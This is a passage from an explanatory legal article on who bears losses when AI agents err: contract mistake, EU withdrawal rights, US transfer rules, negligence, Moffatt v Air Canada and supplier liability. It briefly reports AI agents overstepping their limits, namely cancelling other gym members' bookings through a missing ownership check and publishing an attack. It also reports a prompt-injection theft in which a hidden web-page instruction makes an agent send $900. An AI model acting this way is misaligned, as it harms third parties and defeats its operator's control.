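The first row applies only if she trades in her own name. If the shop is a company, it is not an "individual" and has no right under section 10 to cancel a typing error.

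This case falls in the third row, so the owner would have to rely on the general law of mistake. American courts may release a party from a contract over a serious mistake if that party did not bear the risk of it and the other side had reason to know of the mistake. If she has ordered ten dishes a month for two years, an order for 100 should make the wholesaler suspicious. If this is her first order, 100 is a normal quantity for a shop.

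The wholesaler could argue that she took the risk by letting an agent order without approval. She could reply that she gave it a clear number. No court appears to have decided between these arguments in a case involving a modern AI agent. Either way, she should tell the wholesaler at once and leave the boxes sealed, since selling even a few dishes would make it look as if she had accepted the order.

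She would be in a stronger position if she agreed with the wholesaler beforehand that any order above $500 needs a reply from her own email account, which the agent cannot access. The wholesaler would then have trouble enforcing an $1,800 order that it shipped without that reply.

Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, have drafted clauses for such agreements. The European Law Institute has not approved the draft. It offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome", which businesses can use when they decide who bears the loss:

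- **An action outside the limits in the contract.** An order for 100 dishes would qualify if the contract capped orders at 50.
- **An action the parties could not reasonably expect.** The result would depend on the owner's past orders and on what the agent was known to do.
- **An action that departs from limits the user set in accordance with the contract.** Her instruction to buy ten might qualify, but a maximum quantity in the agent's settings would be better evidence.

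Some versions of these clauses increase a small firm's risk, so they are worth reading carefully. One option limits the parties to approved systems. A firm that used any other system would be bound by that system's actions, would have to compensate the other side for resulting losses, and could lose the right to claim that an outcome was unexpected. An online marketplace could include this option in its standard terms. A shop owner who then switched from an approved agent to OpenClaw might not realise that she had given up her main defence.

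### Sending goods back and recovering payments

Consumers in the European Union can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so they rarely need to prove a mistake. For goods, the period starts on delivery. Since 19 June 2026, traders that sell through a website or app have had to provide a withdrawal function, labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear. The consumer identifies the order and confirms the withdrawal, and the trader must acknowledge it with its date and time.

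This right to return goods suits purchases by agents well. If an agent ordered 100 glass dishes for a household, the buyer would notice them arriving and then have two weeks to act. The buyer may have to pay the return postage, which could be considerable. The kitchenware shop has no such right because it buys as a business. The United States has no general equivalent for online purchases.

The right of withdrawal doesn't cover many of the errands that providers advertise, including booking hotel rooms, car hire, restaurants or leisure activities on a fixed date. It generally doesn't cover flights or food that spoils quickly either. For a service, the 14-day withdrawal period usually starts when the contract is made. If an agent takes out a subscription on the 1st and its operator first sees the charge on the 20th, the period has normally ended, although it lasts longer if the trader never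 told the consumer about the right.

Recovering the money from a bank is a separate matter. US federal law limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers. Someone who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. Waiting longer can raise that limit to $500. A customer who does not report unauthorised transfers within 60 days of the statement showing them can lose everything taken after that.

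These limits don't apply when the customer gave someone else the means of access. If a man lends his debit card to his sister for groceries and she buys a television, he is liable for the full amount under federal regulators' official commentary, unless he had already told the bank that she no longer had permission. An operator who gives an agent access to a bank account is in a similar position. The rules refer to access given to a "person", which software is not, but a bank could treat the agent as the customer's tool and the transfer as the customer's own. Either way, the customer would probably bear the cost of an agent's ordinary mistake.

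Theft by prompt injection is harder to classify. If a hidden instruction on a web page makes an agent send $900 to a stranger, the customer authorised nothing and gained nothing, which matches the legal description of an unauthorised transfer. The bank can argue that the thief never obtained the customer's password and that the payment came from a program the customer had let in. No court appears to have settled this. Until one does, a separate card with a low limit protects a beginner better than the right to dispute the payment. Small firms need this precaution even more, because the rules on electronic transfers cover only consumer accounts.

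### Carelessness towards other people

Contract law rarely covers people who never dealt with the operator. They usually have to prove negligence, meaning that the operator owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused damage that the law recognises.

An employer is generally liable for wrongs that an employee commits at work, even if the employer was not careless. This rule is difficult to extend to an AI agent because it requires a person to have committed the wrong. The Next Web quotes the Australian technology lawyer Hayden Delaney as saying, "Software is not a legal person". A victim would therefore normally have to show that the operator was careless, for example by giving the agent too much access or ignoring a warning.

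Inexperience may not excuse a user from liability. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, because an injury is no less serious when a novice causes it. A court could apply similar reasoning to people who use agents and expect all of them to set a spending limit. But driving requires a licence and training, whereas Muse is advertised to everyone, so a judge might conclude that a reasonable user would rely on its default settings.

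An operator's responsibility also depends on what they have already learned. They may be unable to foresee a first unwanted message, but a second is much easier to foresee if they saw the first and changed nothing. MJ Rathbun's operator knew about the negative reaction to the attack and kept the agent running, so they would have had a weaker excuse for anything it published afterwards.

The California statute AB 316 stops defendants in civil cases from blaming harm on an AI's autonomy, and it covers individuals as well as companies. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault.

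The statute bars operators from arguing that the agent acted by itself, but they may still argue that they could not have foreseen what it would do. Operators who make the second argument will probably have to explain which precautions they took. The two arguments can be hard to distinguish. The statute is new, and higher courts have yet to show how they will separate them.

### A chatbot's promise

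Companies have tried to blame their software before. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline did not allow applications after travel, and it refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The chatbot had linked to another page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages,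 plus interest and fees.

The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot gave information but didn't carry out transactions. But the tribunal's reasoning applies easily to the kitchenware shop, whose agent might promise a $300 refund or tell a customer that a dish is safe on a gas flame. The shop could hardly defend itself by pointing to the correct answer in its returns policy or to the company that built the agent.

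Small firms are also less able than an airline to absorb the cost of such errors. If a shop's agent made the same wrong promise to 40 customers before anyone noticed, and each claim cost $300, the shop would owe $12,000. The owner might not learn of the mistake until the tenth complaint. Reading a sample of the agent's replies every week would cost much less.

### Computer misuse and the gym cancellation

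Computer misuse laws generally punish people for what they intended or knew, even when the act looks like hacking, as cancelling a stranger's gym reservation does. Australia's federal Criminal Code, for instance, makes it an offence to intentionally access or change restricted data, knowing that this is unauthorised. The main British offence also requires both intent and knowledge, and the main US statute covers people who access a computer "intentionally" without authorisation.

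It would be hard to prove from the published facts that Andrew Bird had this intent, because he learned of the cancellation only after it happened and then tried to undo it. The case against him would be even weaker if the cancellation came before he asked about the waiting list.

His position could have been different if he had replied "Great, now remove the other two". He would then have intended the next cancellations and known that the gym had not authorised them, and the agent's candid report would have been evidence against him. An operator who carefully avoids asking how an agent got a result is harder to judge. Some courts treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge, but none appears to have applied this to a vague instruction to an AI agent.

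The prosecution might also have to prove that the data were restricted. A defence lawyer could argue that no barrier protected the cancellation command, since it lacked an ownership check. A prosecutor could answer that members had to sign in, and that the missing check did not amount to permission.

A civil claim by the removed member would face other obstacles. Negligence law seldom compensates for disappointment, and a missed pilates class is not an injury or damage to property. If the member had paid $30 for the class, the simplest remedy would be to ask the gym for a refund. The gym, whose own software was also at fault, might have a claim against Bird if the agent's conduct broke his membership terms, and could probably suspend his account.

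Delaney lists the user, the agent's designer, the model's developer and the operator of the vulnerable system among those who might be liable. The Next Web reports his view that liability depends on what the user authorised, which risks people could reasonably anticipate, and whether the conduct took place in trade or commerce. Bird was booking for himself, so consumer laws that cover only trade would probably not apply to him. They might apply to a personal trainer who used an agent to book popular classes for paying clients. No court is reported to have ruled on the gym case.

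### Operator or supplier?

The argument for placing losses on operators begins with the fact that they decide what to ask for and which accounts to connect, and they benefit when the errand goes well. UNCITRAL's guide lists control and benefit among the factors that can link an action to a person. If buyers could cancel every order that surprised them, sellers might refuse to deal with agents. Operators who hint that an agent should cheat would also have less reason to stop if the agent's supplier paid for the losses.

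However, many operators have no real control over the part that went wrong. The owner of the kitchenware shop can write "ten" clearly, but she can't repair a model that reads it as 100. The supplier can, and one repair protects every customer. The supplier can also spread the cost of errors. The $1,620 in dispute over the dishes might be a month's profit for the shop, but if one order in 10,000 went wrong this way and lost that much, the supplier could cover every loss by charging about 16 cents an order.

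Participants at the European Law Institute's webinar discussed whether suppliers are best placed to avoid the risk. The institute's rules also deal with suppliers' liability to third parties, and *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* describes suppliers' obligations as scaled to the size of the business. Tang suggested that some liability provisions may overburden suppliers and discourage innovation. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission likewise warned against overly rigid obligations.

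These objections are strongest where the supplier could not have known about the danger, for example because it arose from an operator's private arrangement with a relative. They are much weaker where an agent failed to follow a clearly stated number or had no working stop button. In those cases, making the operator pay does little to prevent the next accident, because no warning or court judgment could have improved what the operator did.

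Section 10 of the US Act suggests a sensible middle course, because it places the loss on the side that could have offered a chance to correct the error but did not. For agents, a court or legislature could place the loss on the supplier if the operator never had a clear and timely view of the action, and on the operator if they saw it and went ahead. Sellers and strangers could still claim from the operator first, so they would not have to investigate someone else's software, and the operator could then recover the money from the supplier.

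That would require operators to have an enforceable claim against suppliers. The UNCITRAL model law leaves such claims to other law. A supplier's terms may limit how much it pays, although consumer law in many countries restricts such clauses. Users of free software like OpenClaw may have no company to claim against. A supplier that had to pay would probably demand the agent's records, including those of everything else the agent did for the operator that day.
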